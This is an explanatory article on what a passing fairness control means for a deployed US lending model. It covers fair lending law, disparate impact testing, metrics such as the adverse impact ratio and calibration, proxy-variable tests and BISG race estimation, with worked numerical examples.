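# What it means for a fairness control to pass on a deployed lending model

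## What is a fairness control on a lending model, and what can a pass mean?

A fairness control on a lending model is a repeatable check that compares the model's results for different groups of people, such as Black and white applicants, and passes if the gap between them is within a set limit. If the gap is too wide, the lender has to respond in a way it chose beforehand. US federal law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about fifty years, and for most of that time lenders have used algorithms to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about these checks, and they think US lenders' work is probably the longest-running example of fairness testing for algorithms.

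The fairness result that reaches an executive or a bank examiner is often just one number and the word "passed". The meaning of a pass depends on what the lender measured, which depends on how loan decisions are made.

### From application to decision

Suppose someone asks an online lender for $10,000, repayable over three years. The lender starts with the applicant's income, rent and employment from the application form, and their borrowing history from a credit bureau. Some lenders also use "alternative data". Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored the online lending platform Upstart, gives utility and rent payments, bank account cash flow and education as examples in its first report on the platform, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

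The lender next applies eligibility rules, which are yes-or-no conditions such as a minimum income or no recent bankruptcy. Applicants who meet them go on to the model itself, a statistical formula or machine-learning system fitted to the repayment records of past borrowers. The model predicts an applicant's chance of default, say 6 percent. The lender uses that figure to set a price, charging riskier applicants more, and compares it with an approval cutoff. This applicant would get the loan with a cutoff of 10 percent but not with a cutoff of 5 percent.

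Any of these stages can create a gap between groups, and a check on one stage can miss a gap created at another. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply, and a minimum-income rule rejects 300 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants. The model then approves 70 percent of the remaining applicants in each group, or 490 Black and 630 white applicants. The approval rates are equal among applicants who reached the model, but among everyone who applied they are 49 percent for Black applicants and 63 percent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.78.

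The choice of where to start counting matters in practice because rules and models often fall under different procedures. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US banking agencies exclude deterministic rules from their definition of a model. A bank that used that definition to decide what to test could leave out the income rule.

### What the law forbids

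Two federal statutes make these gaps a legal matter. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers loans for buying, building, improving, repairing or maintaining a home, and any loan secured by a home. Its lending section, *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (United States Code, 2023), forbids discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, handicap, familial status (having children under 18 in the household) or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and handicap and familial status in 1988.

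The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 is much broader. It covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", including credit cards, car loans and business loans as well as mortgages. Congress first wrote it with women in mind. The notes in the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) show that the original Act covered only sex and marital status, and that its stated purpose was to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers" without regard to either. Amendments in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Act also gives rejected applicants the right to a statement of the specific reasons. A mortgage falls under both statutes. The $10,000 personal loan falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act alone, unless it is for home repairs such as a new roof, in which case both apply.

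People who share one of the listed traits form a protected group. The lender measures their outcomes against those of a comparison group, often white or male applicants.

Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking these laws. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait or a close stand-in for it, known as a close proxy. Relman Colfax explains that a policy that explicitly sorts people by race counts even if the lender adopted it with good intentions. A model that took race as an input would be a clear case. Age is a partial exception because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a statistically sound scoring system consider it, provided the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Neither agencies nor courts have clearly defined a close proxy, but Relman Colfax reports that the term is commonly understood to mean a variable that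 predicts repayment solely or largely because it tracks a protected trait. A small geographic area is the standard example, because American neighborhoods are so segregated.

A disparate impact claim challenges a model or rule that is neutral on its face. The claim has three steps. The first is to show that the model or rule disproportionately harms a protected group. The second is to ask whether it serves a legitimate business need, which for a lender usually means predicting who will repay. If it does, the third is to ask whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. A lender that keeps the original when such an alternative is available breaks the law.

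In April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this second theory, disparate impact, from the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it writes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Civil rights and community groups have sued to reverse the change, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

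When reviewers compare groups under a fully automated model, they generally don't hold income and credit score constant. Relman Colfax explains that holding the credit score constant assumes that the score is justified and that nothing better exists, which the later steps are supposed to find out. Another score might predict repayment just as well with a narrower gap between groups, and the adjusted comparison would hide that. The adjustment makes sense where loan officers use their own discretion, because there the worry is that an officer treated two similar people differently.

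### What makes a check a control

To risk managers, a control is a check that runs on a schedule, leaves a record and triggers a response. A consultant's one-off study before launch doesn't qualify, however good its statistics, because it isn't repeated and doesn't trigger a response. A deployed model needs repeated checks because its results can shift even when the code stays the same, for example when a new advertising campaign brings in different applicants or the lender tightens the cutoff in a bad year.

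The Federal Reserve's guidance describes the same parts for controls on a model's accuracy. A bank monitors the model as its products, clients and markets change, compares performance with thresholds it has set, keeps documentation, and has procedures for dealing with problems. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say no bank will face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as financial loss, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. A fairness control has the same parts but is meant to catch harm to the applicant.

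There is now less supervisory text connecting the two. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) on the same day as the Federal Reserve's letter. The bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, one of the documents Relman Colfax had cited for the rule that a lender may not award points by race. The rule still stands because it rests on the statutes.

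As a fairness control, a lender's fair lending team might calculate each group's approval rate every quarter, using all the applications from the previous three months. The team would then divide the protected group's rate by the comparison group's and file the result. If the ratio fell below 0.90, the team would have 60 days to look for an alternative model and report what it found. Another lender could choose a different metric, schedule, pass mark and deadline.

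Real programs resemble this to varying degrees. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at an institution under these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, and nearly all had formal testing procedures. The lender typically starts by rating each model by how directly it affects consumers. It reviews the model's input variables for protected traits and proxies, sometimes sorting them into green, yellow and red lists. It reserves the full disparate impact analysis for the riskiest models, such as those for approval and pricing.

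The response is the weak part. Interviewees described fair lending teams as advisers whose advice the business may decline. One engineer explained that an executive can decide that a less discriminatory model is not worth the cost, go ahead with the original and take on the legal risk, all within company policy. The Federal Reserve's guidance asks that the people who challenge a model have the standing to bring about change. By these accounts, the people who challenge a model on fairness often don't have it. (The researchers found their interviewees through their own networks and referrals, so the study is good evidence that such things happen and poor evidence of how often.)

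### Four things a pass can mean

The dispute over Upstart shows how much a pass can leave unsettled. The company uses machine learning and many kinds of data, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy organizations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that educational criteria could lead to discriminatory lending, especially for communities of color. Upstart replied that its own fair lending analyses, including those it had shared with the CFPB, had found no violations. Relman Colfax took no side in its first report. The two positions may have been compatible, because a model can hurt people even when the lender's tests find no violation.

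"The control passed" can stand for at least four of them:

1. The lender ran the test and kept a record.
2. The number cleared its threshold.
3. The lender met its legal duty.
4. Borrowers came to no harm.

The question is how far each of these supports the next. There are reasons to doubt every link, and the reasons differ in kind.

A lender can have a record of a passed control without having tested the model much. Because lenders match the depth of testing to a model's risk rating, a model with a low rating may pass after a lighter review that never compares approval rates. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that it documented its searches for alternatives to show regulators it had done the work, and that the motive was more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to prevent lawsuits. Several interviewees thought the work would not happen at all without regulators, so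 examinations do lead to real testing, but they also make the documentation itself a goal.

A passing metric can fall short of the legal duty in several ways. No US regulator has prescribed the metric, so the lender picks one. The same lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with that group's historical rate, and considered the model low in fair lending risk if it did not make the disparity worse. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't test for what opens a disparate impact claim. Relman Colfax is explicit that a model can be reasonably accurate for every group and still reject one of them far more often, and a lender with such a model still has to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Testing may also leave out protected traits. One engineer reported that it mostly stopped at race and sex, although the statutes list several more. An approval ratio covers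 only approvals, while the CFPB says its regulation also covers servicing and collection. Even for approvals, Relman Colfax regards statistical testing as insufficient without staff training, reviews of credit policy and a look at how the lender uses the model.

A lender can also miss its pass mark without breaking the law, if the model serves a real business need and nobody can find a fairer model that serves it equally well. The threshold is a signal to look further, and neither a pass nor a failure proves whether the lender discriminated.

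Statistics help least with the last link, from legal duty to harm. Disparate impact law allows a gap that is justified and unavoidable, but the people it disadvantages still go without the loan. Relman Colfax cites a CFPB estimate that 26 million Americans have no credit history and another 19 million have one too thin or too stale to score. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white or Asian Americans to be among them. Lenders commonly refuse these applicants, and could refuse all of them while using a lawful model and keeping a clean compliance record. Refusal keeps them from building a credit history, and many of them may be good risks.

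Approvals can also harm borrowers. Every metric that compares approval rates counts an approval as a good outcome, even when the borrower cannot afford the loan and defaults a year later.

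## How is a legal duty turned into a test that a computer can run?

The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid discrimination but contain no formula for measuring it. To test for it with a program, the lender has to supply a table of applications, a calculation and a number to compare the result with. One engineer told Black and colleagues that any method would do "as long as it's reasonable".

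Turning the legal duty into a test is still useful after the CFPB's change to its regulation, because mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act and some states have their own rules. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the industry has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule.

### What the lender has to decide first

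A program can't return "pass" or "fail" until someone has made at least seven decisions. The specification below lists them, and the code after it uses them.

```
applicants:  everyone who passed the eligibility rules
period:      applications received January 1 to March 31
outcome:     approved or refused (approved is the good result)
groups:      Black vs. white, Hispanic vs. white,
             women vs. men, 62 and over vs. under 62
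metric:      adverse impact ratio (AIR), plus a z-test
threshold:   fail if AIR < 0.90 and z > 2
on failure:  search for a less discriminatory alternative,
             report within 60 days

for each pair (protected group, comparison group):
    p   = approvals / applications in the protected group
    c   = approvals / applications in the comparison group
    AIR = p / c
    z   = (c - p) / standard error of (c - p)
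    if AIR < 0.90 and z > 2: record a failure for this pair
return PASS if no pair failed
```

The example is invented, but most of its settings match those in Relman Colfax's second report on Upstart (November 2021), which describes a real test in unusual detail. Changing almost any line of the example can change the test's result.

Relman Colfax counted only applicants whom at least one of Upstart's partner banks would have considered, because the model never evaluated the others. It compared that pool with everyone who had applied in the quarter and found a similar mix of groups, so the exclusion probably did little harm. If an income rule had turned away three times as many Black applicants as white ones, the exclusion would have hidden most of the problem.

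*Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014) bases a legal argument for a narrow pool on *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court case about jobs that compared outcomes among "otherwise-qualified" people. For a credit card mailing, the paper would exclude people who are dead, underage or already customers, and nobody is likely to object. But it would also exclude people with no credit history, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic. If they are removed before the test compares outcomes, the test can't detect a gap caused by removing them.

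The outcome to measure is also hard to define. Upstart's model predicts each applicant's risk, the system converts the risk into an interest rate, and the bank refuses anyone whose rate would exceed its maximum. Relman Colfax measured the gap at all three points. It noted that a bank with a low maximum rate tends to show a wide gap in approvals, while a bank with a high maximum approves more people and shows the gap in prices instead. It ran the test with the limits of one large partner, which had the highest maximum rate, so the setup favored a small approval gap. It also gave every applicant the same loan amount and term so that differences in their requests would not affect the comparison.

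The test must also specify which outcome is unfavorable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) examined lending models that predict default, where a high ratio is unfavorable because it means a group is flagged more often. On data from the online lender Lending Club, one model flagged the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.78 times as often as the highest-income quarter. A program that fails only ratios below 0.80 would pass that model. On a second set of loans, a correction meant to make the results fairer moved the ratio between partnerships and corporations from 0.65 to 1.04, which looks almost equal. But it did so by raising the predicted default rate for every type of business from about 2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent, when only 5 percent had defaulted. A log should therefore record the rates as well as the ratio.

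To compare groups, lenders outside the mortgage market usually have to estimate applicants' race. In the case studied in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the usual shortcuts for doing so made the adverse impact ratio (AIR) look closer to parity than it was.

The "and" in the threshold line also matters. Under Relman Colfax's rule, as in the code above, a gap triggers a search for alternatives only if it is both statistically significant (larger than chance would plausibly produce) and practically significant (large enough to care about). If a lender wrote "or" instead, its model would fail the test far more often.

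### Approval gaps

Suppose 8,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply during the quarter. The lender approves 60 percent of the white applicants, or 4,800, and 50 percent of the Black applicants, or 1,000.

```
AIR = protected group's approval rate / comparison group's approval rate
    = 0.50 / 0.60
    = 0.83
```

The two-proportion z-test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce.

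```
z = (c - p) / sqrt( r × (1 - r) × (1/Nc + 1/Np) )

r      = approval rate for both groups together = 5,800 / 10,000 = 0.58
Nc, Np = number of applicants in the comparison and protected groups

z = 0.10 / sqrt( 0.58 × 0.42 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000) )
  = 0.10 / 0.0123
  = 8.1
```

Analysts usually call a gap significant when z exceeds 2, and a z of 8 practically rules out chance. So the same decisions pass with a threshold of 0.80 (a rule of thumb from employment law) and fail with the stricter 0.90, but the gap is highly significant whichever threshold is used.

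The z-test depends heavily on the number of applicants. With 80 white and 20 Black applicants and the same approval rates, the AIR would still be 0.83 but z would drop to 0.8, and the code above would return a pass because it requires both conditions for a failure. Even if the lender approved only 40 percent of those 20 Black applicants, lowering the AIR to 0.67, z would be 1.6 and the code would still return a pass. At 30 percent, z would be 2.4 and the code would record a failure. With a million applicants, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point would be statistically significant. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring, relied on the ratio because even minor gaps become significant with thousands of applicants.

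*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) points out another limit of the z-test, which can only show whether the true ratio differs from 1, not whether it is below a pass mark of 0.80 or 0.90. For that, the lender needs a confidence interval around the ratio itself. In the example, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.87, so the lender can be confident that its true ratio is under 0.90 but not that it is over 0.80, even though the log shows a pass at 0.80.

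The result also depends on whether the test counts approvals or refusals. The lender refused 50 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 1.25. In fair housing cases, which usually concern rejections, the rule of thumb treats a ratio of 1.25 or more as a sign of disparate impact. The lender's decisions therefore fail this test, even though they pass the four-fifths rule. The two thresholds are inverses, since 1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25, but the ratio of refusals isn't the inverse of the ratio of approvals. The inverse of the AIR here is only 1.20.

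*What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a note from the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), points out that the AIR can fall even while a protected group gains loans. If a new model approved 70 percent of the white applicants and 55 percent of the Black applicants, the lender would make 100 more loans to Black borrowers, but its AIR would drop to 0.79. Some lenders therefore also report the marginal effect, which in its simplest form is the gap between the two approval rates. That gap would grow from 10 percentage points under the old model to 15 under the new one. Neither measure shows the 100 extra loans, which appear only in the loan counts.

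CRA also recommends calculating the AIR at every possible score cutoff, not just the one in use, so that a lender that expects to change its cutoff can see beforehand where the model would start to fail. In CRA's example, a cutoff of 600 approves 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, for an AIR of 0.60.

### Price gaps

Lenders use the standardized mean difference for interest rates, credit limits, and scores that feed into a larger decision. These aren't yes-or-no outcomes, so there are no approval rates to compare as a ratio.

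```
SMD = (protected group's average - comparison group's average)
      / standard deviation across all applicants
```

Suppose white applicants receive an average interest rate of 18 percent and Black applicants 19.5 percent, and rates across all applicants have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is 1.5 divided by 6, or 0.25. Relman Colfax's limit was 0.30, so this lender passes. On a three-year, $10,000 loan, the higher average rate adds about $270 to the total payments.

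For averages, the counterpart of the z-test is the t-test. If all 10,000 applicants receive a rate, t is about 10, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Whether the gap is large by the SMD depends on the standard deviation of the lender's rates. A lender whose rates vary less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, would have an SMD of 0.50 and fail with the same $270 gap. Dividing by each lender's own standard deviation makes gaps comparable across models, but it also makes the test more lenient toward lenders whose rates vary widely.

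### Whether to adjust for credit factors

All of these figures compare whole groups. A lender could instead compare Black and white applicants with similar credit. Suppose the lender in the running example relies on a credit score and approves 80 percent of the applicants who score 650 or more and 30 percent of the rest.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
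| Score of 650 or more | 80% of 4,800 | 80% of 800 | 1.00 |
| Score below 650 | 30% of 3,200 | 30% of 1,200 | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 60% of 8,000 | 50% of 2,000 | 0.83 |

The adjusted test finds no gap at all. The whole difference comes from the share of each group that scores above 650.

The adjusted comparison suits decisions that loan officers make by hand. Skanderson and Ritter describe the usual version of this test, a logistic regression that predicts refusals from the lender's written credit criteria and an indicator for group membership. If the indicator still predicts refusals after controlling for the criteria, reviewers search individual files for pairs of similar applicants whom the lender treated differently. The regression can falsely indicate unequal treatment or miss it, because it never includes everything an officer saw.

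Almost any automated model would pass the adjusted test, because a program that applies one score to everyone will treat people with equal scores equally. A pass therefore provides little information.

Not all analysts accept this. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026), which uses federal mortgage data for 2023, calculates the ratio within clusters of financially similar applicants to separate discrimination from legitimate risk. It also attributes the four-fifths rule to lending law, though the rule comes from employment guidelines. Skanderson and Ritter have a better argument for some kind of adjustment. They say that a gap in average scores proves little, because one group may really be riskier on average, and that a proper test should check whether a model treats people *of the same risk* equally. They define risk by how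 borrowers actually repaid, which doesn't depend on the score, and this leads to a different family of metrics.

### Equal error rates and equal calibration

Calibration and error-rate metrics compare the model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted default risk of 10 percent, about 10 percent default, whichever group they belong to. Error-rate metrics measure how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid and how often it approves people who go on to default. One of them, the equal opportunity difference, is the approval rate among people in the protected group who would repay, minus the same rate in the comparison group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses it alongside the approval ratio to audit hiring software.

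A model generally can't have both kinds of equality, though each sounds like something a fair model should have. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 80 percent of A and 70 percent of B would repay. The model sorts everyone into a low-risk band, where 10 percent default, and a high-risk band, where 60 percent default. These rates are the same for both groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The lender approves the low-risk band.

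| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band, approved | 720 repay, 80 default | 540 repay, 60 default |
| High-risk band, refused | 80 would repay, 120 would default | 160 would repay, 240 would default |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| Default rate among approved | 10% | 10% |
| Good payers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 700 (23%) |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

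A reliable payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be turned down as one in group A, and the equal opportunity difference is about −0.13. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.75.

The lender could lower the refusal rate for good payers in group B to 10 percent by approving some of the group's high-risk band. It can't tell who in that band will repay, so it would have to approve 225 people to reach 90 good payers, and the other 135 would default. Then 24 percent of group B's approved borrowers would default, compared with 10 percent of group A's. The lender would also be using group membership to decide who gets a loan, which US law treats as disparate treatment.

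Better modeling doesn't remove the conflict, short of perfect prediction. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about risk scores in criminal justice. In lending terms, her identity is:

```
f = [r / (1 - r)] × [(1 - v) / v] × t

r = share of the group who would repay
v = share of approved applicants who repay
t = share of good payers whom the lender approves
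f = share of defaulters whom the lender approves
```

If two groups have the same v and t but different r, their f must also differ, unless every approved borrower repays. The formula gives 0.40 for group A and 0.20 for group B, as in the table.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. In a calibrated score, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of people who default. Let d be the group's default rate, x the average predicted risk of people who repay, and y the average predicted risk of people who default. Then (1 − d)x + dy = d, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = d / (1 − d). If two groups have the same x and the same y, they must have the same default rate. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, when the model is never wrong. In the table,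 the people who would repay have an average predicted risk of 15 percent in group A and 21 percent in group B, although the score is accurate for both bands.

A lender whose groups of applicants repay at different rates has to choose which kind of equality to give up. Equal approval rates also conflict with calibration if the lender uses one cutoff for everyone and the groups' scores are distributed differently.

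### Why lenders compare approvals and prices

The usual fair lending tests compare outcomes between groups. Black and colleagues' interviewees named the adverse impact ratio (AIR), the standardized mean difference (SMD) and marginal effects as the standard measures. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) explains that regulators and courts have generally looked at gaps in favorable outcomes regardless of repayment rates, while academic researchers have concentrated on balancing error rates. Some fairness software took the academic approach. Hall and colleagues warn that a lender that chooses its models by error rates alone could do worse on the traditional measures.

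The legal reason to avoid an error-rate test is the order of steps in a disparate impact claim. The claim starts with disproportionate harm, which here means refusals. Differences in repayment come later, as part of the lender's justification. An error-rate test would mix the two steps, letting a lender justify the gap before anyone had measured it. Lenders adopted the AIR and the SMD partly because both had long been used in employment cases.

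There is also a practical reason, which would probably be enough by itself. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its files lack the "would repay" figures in the high-risk row of the table. Even for the loans it made, it has to wait months or years for repayment data, while it knows approvals and prices the same day.

Calibration is easier to check among approved borrowers, and lenders do check it. CRA suggests sorting borrowers into ten bands by score and comparing default rates between groups within each band. In its example, one group defaults more often in every band, with rates of 90 percent versus 80 percent in the riskiest band and 20 percent versus 15 percent in the safest. CRA concludes that the score underestimates that group's risk, and so benefits the group even if its AIR is below 0.80.

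That reasonably answers the charge that a score is rigged against a group, but it shows little about whether the score can identify the group's good payers. Group B's score in the table above is perfectly calibrated, yet the lender using it still refuses 23 percent of the group's good payers. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that fair lending has focused too narrowly on equal outcomes and should also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. Relman Colfax gives accuracy a secondary role. It would reject an alternative model that narrowed one group's approval gap but predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for another group.

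### The test for stand-in variables

These metrics don't measure how the model uses its inputs, so a lender needs a separate test for disparate treatment to find inputs that act as close proxies for a protected trait. A model may or may not contain such a proxy, whether its approval gap is zero or large.

The test has two parts because the definition of a proxy does. An input is a proxy if it strongly predicts group membership and its link to group membership is why it predicts default. Many legitimate inputs meet the first condition. Income, for instance, differs between racial groups, but it also bears on whether someone can repay.

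A small example shows how to test the second condition. Suppose that 20 percent of Black borrowers and 10 percent of white borrowers default, wherever they live. North Side is 80 percent Black and South Side is 20 percent Black. Then 18 percent of North Side borrowers and 12 percent of South Side borrowers default, so a model that uses only addresses will rate North Side borrowers as riskier. If the model is fit to white borrowers alone, who default at 10 percent in both places, the address no longer predicts default, which shows that all of its predictive power came from race.

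Skanderson and Ritter describe this method for credit scoring models. The analyst either refits the model on a single group or adds group membership as an input, then checks whether the weights on the other inputs change much. If an area predicts default because its local economy is weak, Skanderson and Ritter suggest that the lender measure the local economy directly, which may produce a better model with less legal risk. The method's results depend on how a proxy is defined. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports that the Federal Reserve, using 2007 data, concluded that the characteristics behind credit scores do not act as proxies for race, but the Federal Reserve used its own definition of a proxy, which the paper criticizes.

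Relman Colfax applied a two-stage version to Upstart. It first built simpler models to predict each borrower's estimated race and national origin from Upstart's inputs, and compared them with random guessing in proportion to each group's size. On F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, guessing scored 0.434, a linear model 0.495 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 0.480. Relman Colfax judged those gains too small to matter.

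Relman Colfax then ranked the inputs individually by a statistic called information value, with 0.3 as the level that would flag an input for closer review. Every input scored below 0.1, so the firm did not run the second stage, which would have retrained Upstart's own model separately on white and non-white applicants, with and without the flagged inputs.

This is fairly strong evidence about single inputs. It is weaker than it looks, though, because the race labels were estimates, and errors in the labels make any input seem to predict race less well than it does.

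The larger problem is that inputs can reveal race in combination even when none does so alone. For example, a model might use two yes-or-no inputs. Half of the Black applicants have "yes" for both and half have "no" for both, while half of the white applicants have "yes" then "no" and half have "no" then "yes". Each input is "yes" for exactly half of each group, so ranking the inputs one by one would show no link between either of them and race. But the two answers match for every Black applicant and differ for every white applicant, so together they identify everyone's race without error.

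Real data won't be that neat, but machine-learning models form combinations of this sort automatically, and the combinations don't appear in any list of variables that a reviewer could inspect. The random forest can also combine inputs, so its low score is some reassurance. But it is a different model from Upstart's, and it doesn't show which combinations Upstart's model had formed. Relman Colfax concluded that the firm couldn't rule out proxies, and suggested that Upstart keep weighing a more interpretable model against the advantages of its current one.

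## How does the test know who belongs to which group, and whom does it miss?

To compare approval rates by race, a lender has to know each applicant's race, and for most loans it doesn't. Regulation B, the CFPB's main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The ban keeps race out of the lending decision, but it also leaves the lender without the data it would need to check for discrimination. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that a lender may invite applicants to volunteer this information for compliance testing only.

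Mortgages are the main exception. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders must collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity, along with their income, the property's location and the outcome of the application. The public data omit names and don't show whether borrowers repaid.

Small-business loans will become a partial exception. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that, under a CFPB rule of May 2026, only lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year will have to collect data, and only on businesses with revenue of up to $1 million. Collection starts in January 2028, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Lenders that offer credit cards, car loans or personal loans still have to estimate race.

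### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version its analysts used. They started with a Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames that shows what share of people with each name belong to each of six groups: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiracial. They then matched the applicant's address to a small census area, calculated what share of each group's national population lives there, and combined the surname and address data using Bayes' theorem.

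```
P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race)
                          ÷ the sum of that product over all groups

Surname: 60% Black, 40% white
Area:    home to twice as large a share of Black Americans
         as of white Americans

Black:   0.60 × 2 = 1.2        1.2 / 1.6 = 75%
White:   0.40 × 1 = 0.4        0.4 / 1.6 = 25%
```

The area in this example needn't be mostly Black. The country has almost six times as many white adults as Black adults, so an area with twice as large a share of the country's Black adults as of its white adults would still have about three white adults for every Black one. An address can also lower the estimated probability that someone is Black. About 22 percent of Americans named Smith are Black, but the estimate for a Smith in California is 17 percent, because a smaller share of the country's Black residents than of its white residents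 lives there.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. The CFPB notes that the estimates would be less accurate if, for example, Black families named Jones preferred a particular neighborhood. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), a study of voting, points out that a woman who takes her husband's surname gets an estimate that reflects his race. If women in interracial marriages differ from other women in the outcome under study, the errors don't average out.

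The CFPB checked BISG against 216,798 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which people had reported their race. It had to drop 12 percent of them, nearly all because the surname wasn't on the census list. Among the rest, BISG gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen other applicant 95 percent of the time. But the probabilities added up to 14,262 Black applicants when only 11,871 had reported being Black, probably because mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population that the census describes.

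### Weights and cutoffs

A lender can use these probabilities in two common ways. It can assign a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it reaches a cutoff, often 80 percent, the default in the compliance software that Marquis' *BISG Proxy* page describes. Or it can divide each person among the groups according to the probabilities, as Relman Colfax did at Upstart, so that someone with even odds of being Black or white counts as half an applicant in each group.

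A cutoff misses many members of a group. In the CFPB's sample, an 80 percent cutoff labels 5,210 applicants as Black, of whom 4,630 had reported being Black. Those 4,630 are only 39 percent of the Black applicants in the sample. The test puts the rest in another group or leaves them out.

Weighting includes every applicant, but it can still give the wrong ratio. Suppose a lender's 2,000 applicants live in two neighborhoods and the lender estimates race from addresses alone.

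| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| East Side | 656 of 800 (82%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| West Side | 148 of 200 (74%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| Both | 804 of 1,000 (80.4%) | 716 of 1,000 (71.6%) |

The true adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.89, so the lender should fail at a pass mark of 0.90. But the lender knows only that it approved 812 of 1,000 applicants from the East Side, which is 20 percent Black, and 708 of 1,000 from the West Side, which is 80 percent Black. Its result depends on how it estimates the AIR from these figures.

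| Method | White approval rate | Black approval rate | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 80.4% | 71.6% | 0.89 |
| 80% cutoff | 81.2% | 70.8% | 0.87 |
| Weighting by probability | 79.1% | 72.9% | 0.92 |
| Regression on probability | 84.7% | 67.3% | 0.80 |

The lender passes when the test uses weighting. Black applicants make up a fifth of the East Side's applicants, and the method assigns them the neighborhood's average approval rate of 81.2 percent. Their real rate was 78 percent, so weighting hides part of the gap between Black and white neighbors. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in a group's estimated rate is the negative of the average covariance between membership and approval within each place, divided by the group's share of all applicants. Here the covariance for Black applicants is −0.64 percentage points in each neighborhood and their share is one half, so their estimated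 rate is 1.3 points too high. Weighting would be exact if Black and white applicants in the same neighborhood had equal approval rates.

The cutoff errs in the other direction because it counts Black East Siders as white. They were approved more often than Black West Siders, so leaving them out lowers the measured Black approval rate.

The regression in the last row assumes that approval depends on race and not on place. It finds the pair of rates that would produce both neighborhoods' totals, so it attributes the whole advantage of living on the East Side to race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* and similar papers recommend versions of this method because it can recover the true rates when its assumption holds, but the assumption doesn't hold here.

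### What the validation studies found

Chen and colleagues tested cutoffs and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications, estimating race from census tracts because the public data have no surnames. Cutoffs overstated the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated it. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 90 percent increased the overstatement and left 63 percent of applicants without a label, up from 6.5 percent. Full BISG also uses surnames, so its errors should be smaller, but it can err for the same reasons.

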